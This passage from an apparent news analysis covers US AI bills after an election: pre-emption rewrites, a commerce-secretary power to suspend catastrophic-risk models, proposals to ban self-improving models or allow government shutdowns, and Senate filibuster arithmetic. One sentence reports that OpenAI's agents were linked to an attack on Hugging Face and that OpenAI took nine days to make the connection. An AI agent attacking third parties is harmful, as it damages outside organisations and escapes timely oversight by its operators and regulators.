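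After the election, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so accelerationists would lose most of what they wanted from pre-emption. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

Besides allowing inspections, the act would let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would need timely information to use this power. In July OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so a secretary who relied on the company's reports could not have acted sooner. The secretary would also have to be willing to use the power, and works for a president who opposes slowing down.

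Other proposals go further. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place, and Ted Lieu plans one that would let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. By December, a new bipartisan AI safety caucus had more than two dozen members in the House.

Passing any of these bills will be harder than winning the election was. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need four Republicans even if every Democrat votes in favour. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, mentioned the 60-vote requirement after the election. His side needs only 41 senators, not a majority, to keep the present rules.

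The federal filibuster cannot block state bills, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. State legislatures could restore the limits on releasing dangerous models that the governors of California and New York removed. The Justice Department could challenge such laws in court, but unless a judge blocked them, companies would have to comply or stop selling in those states.
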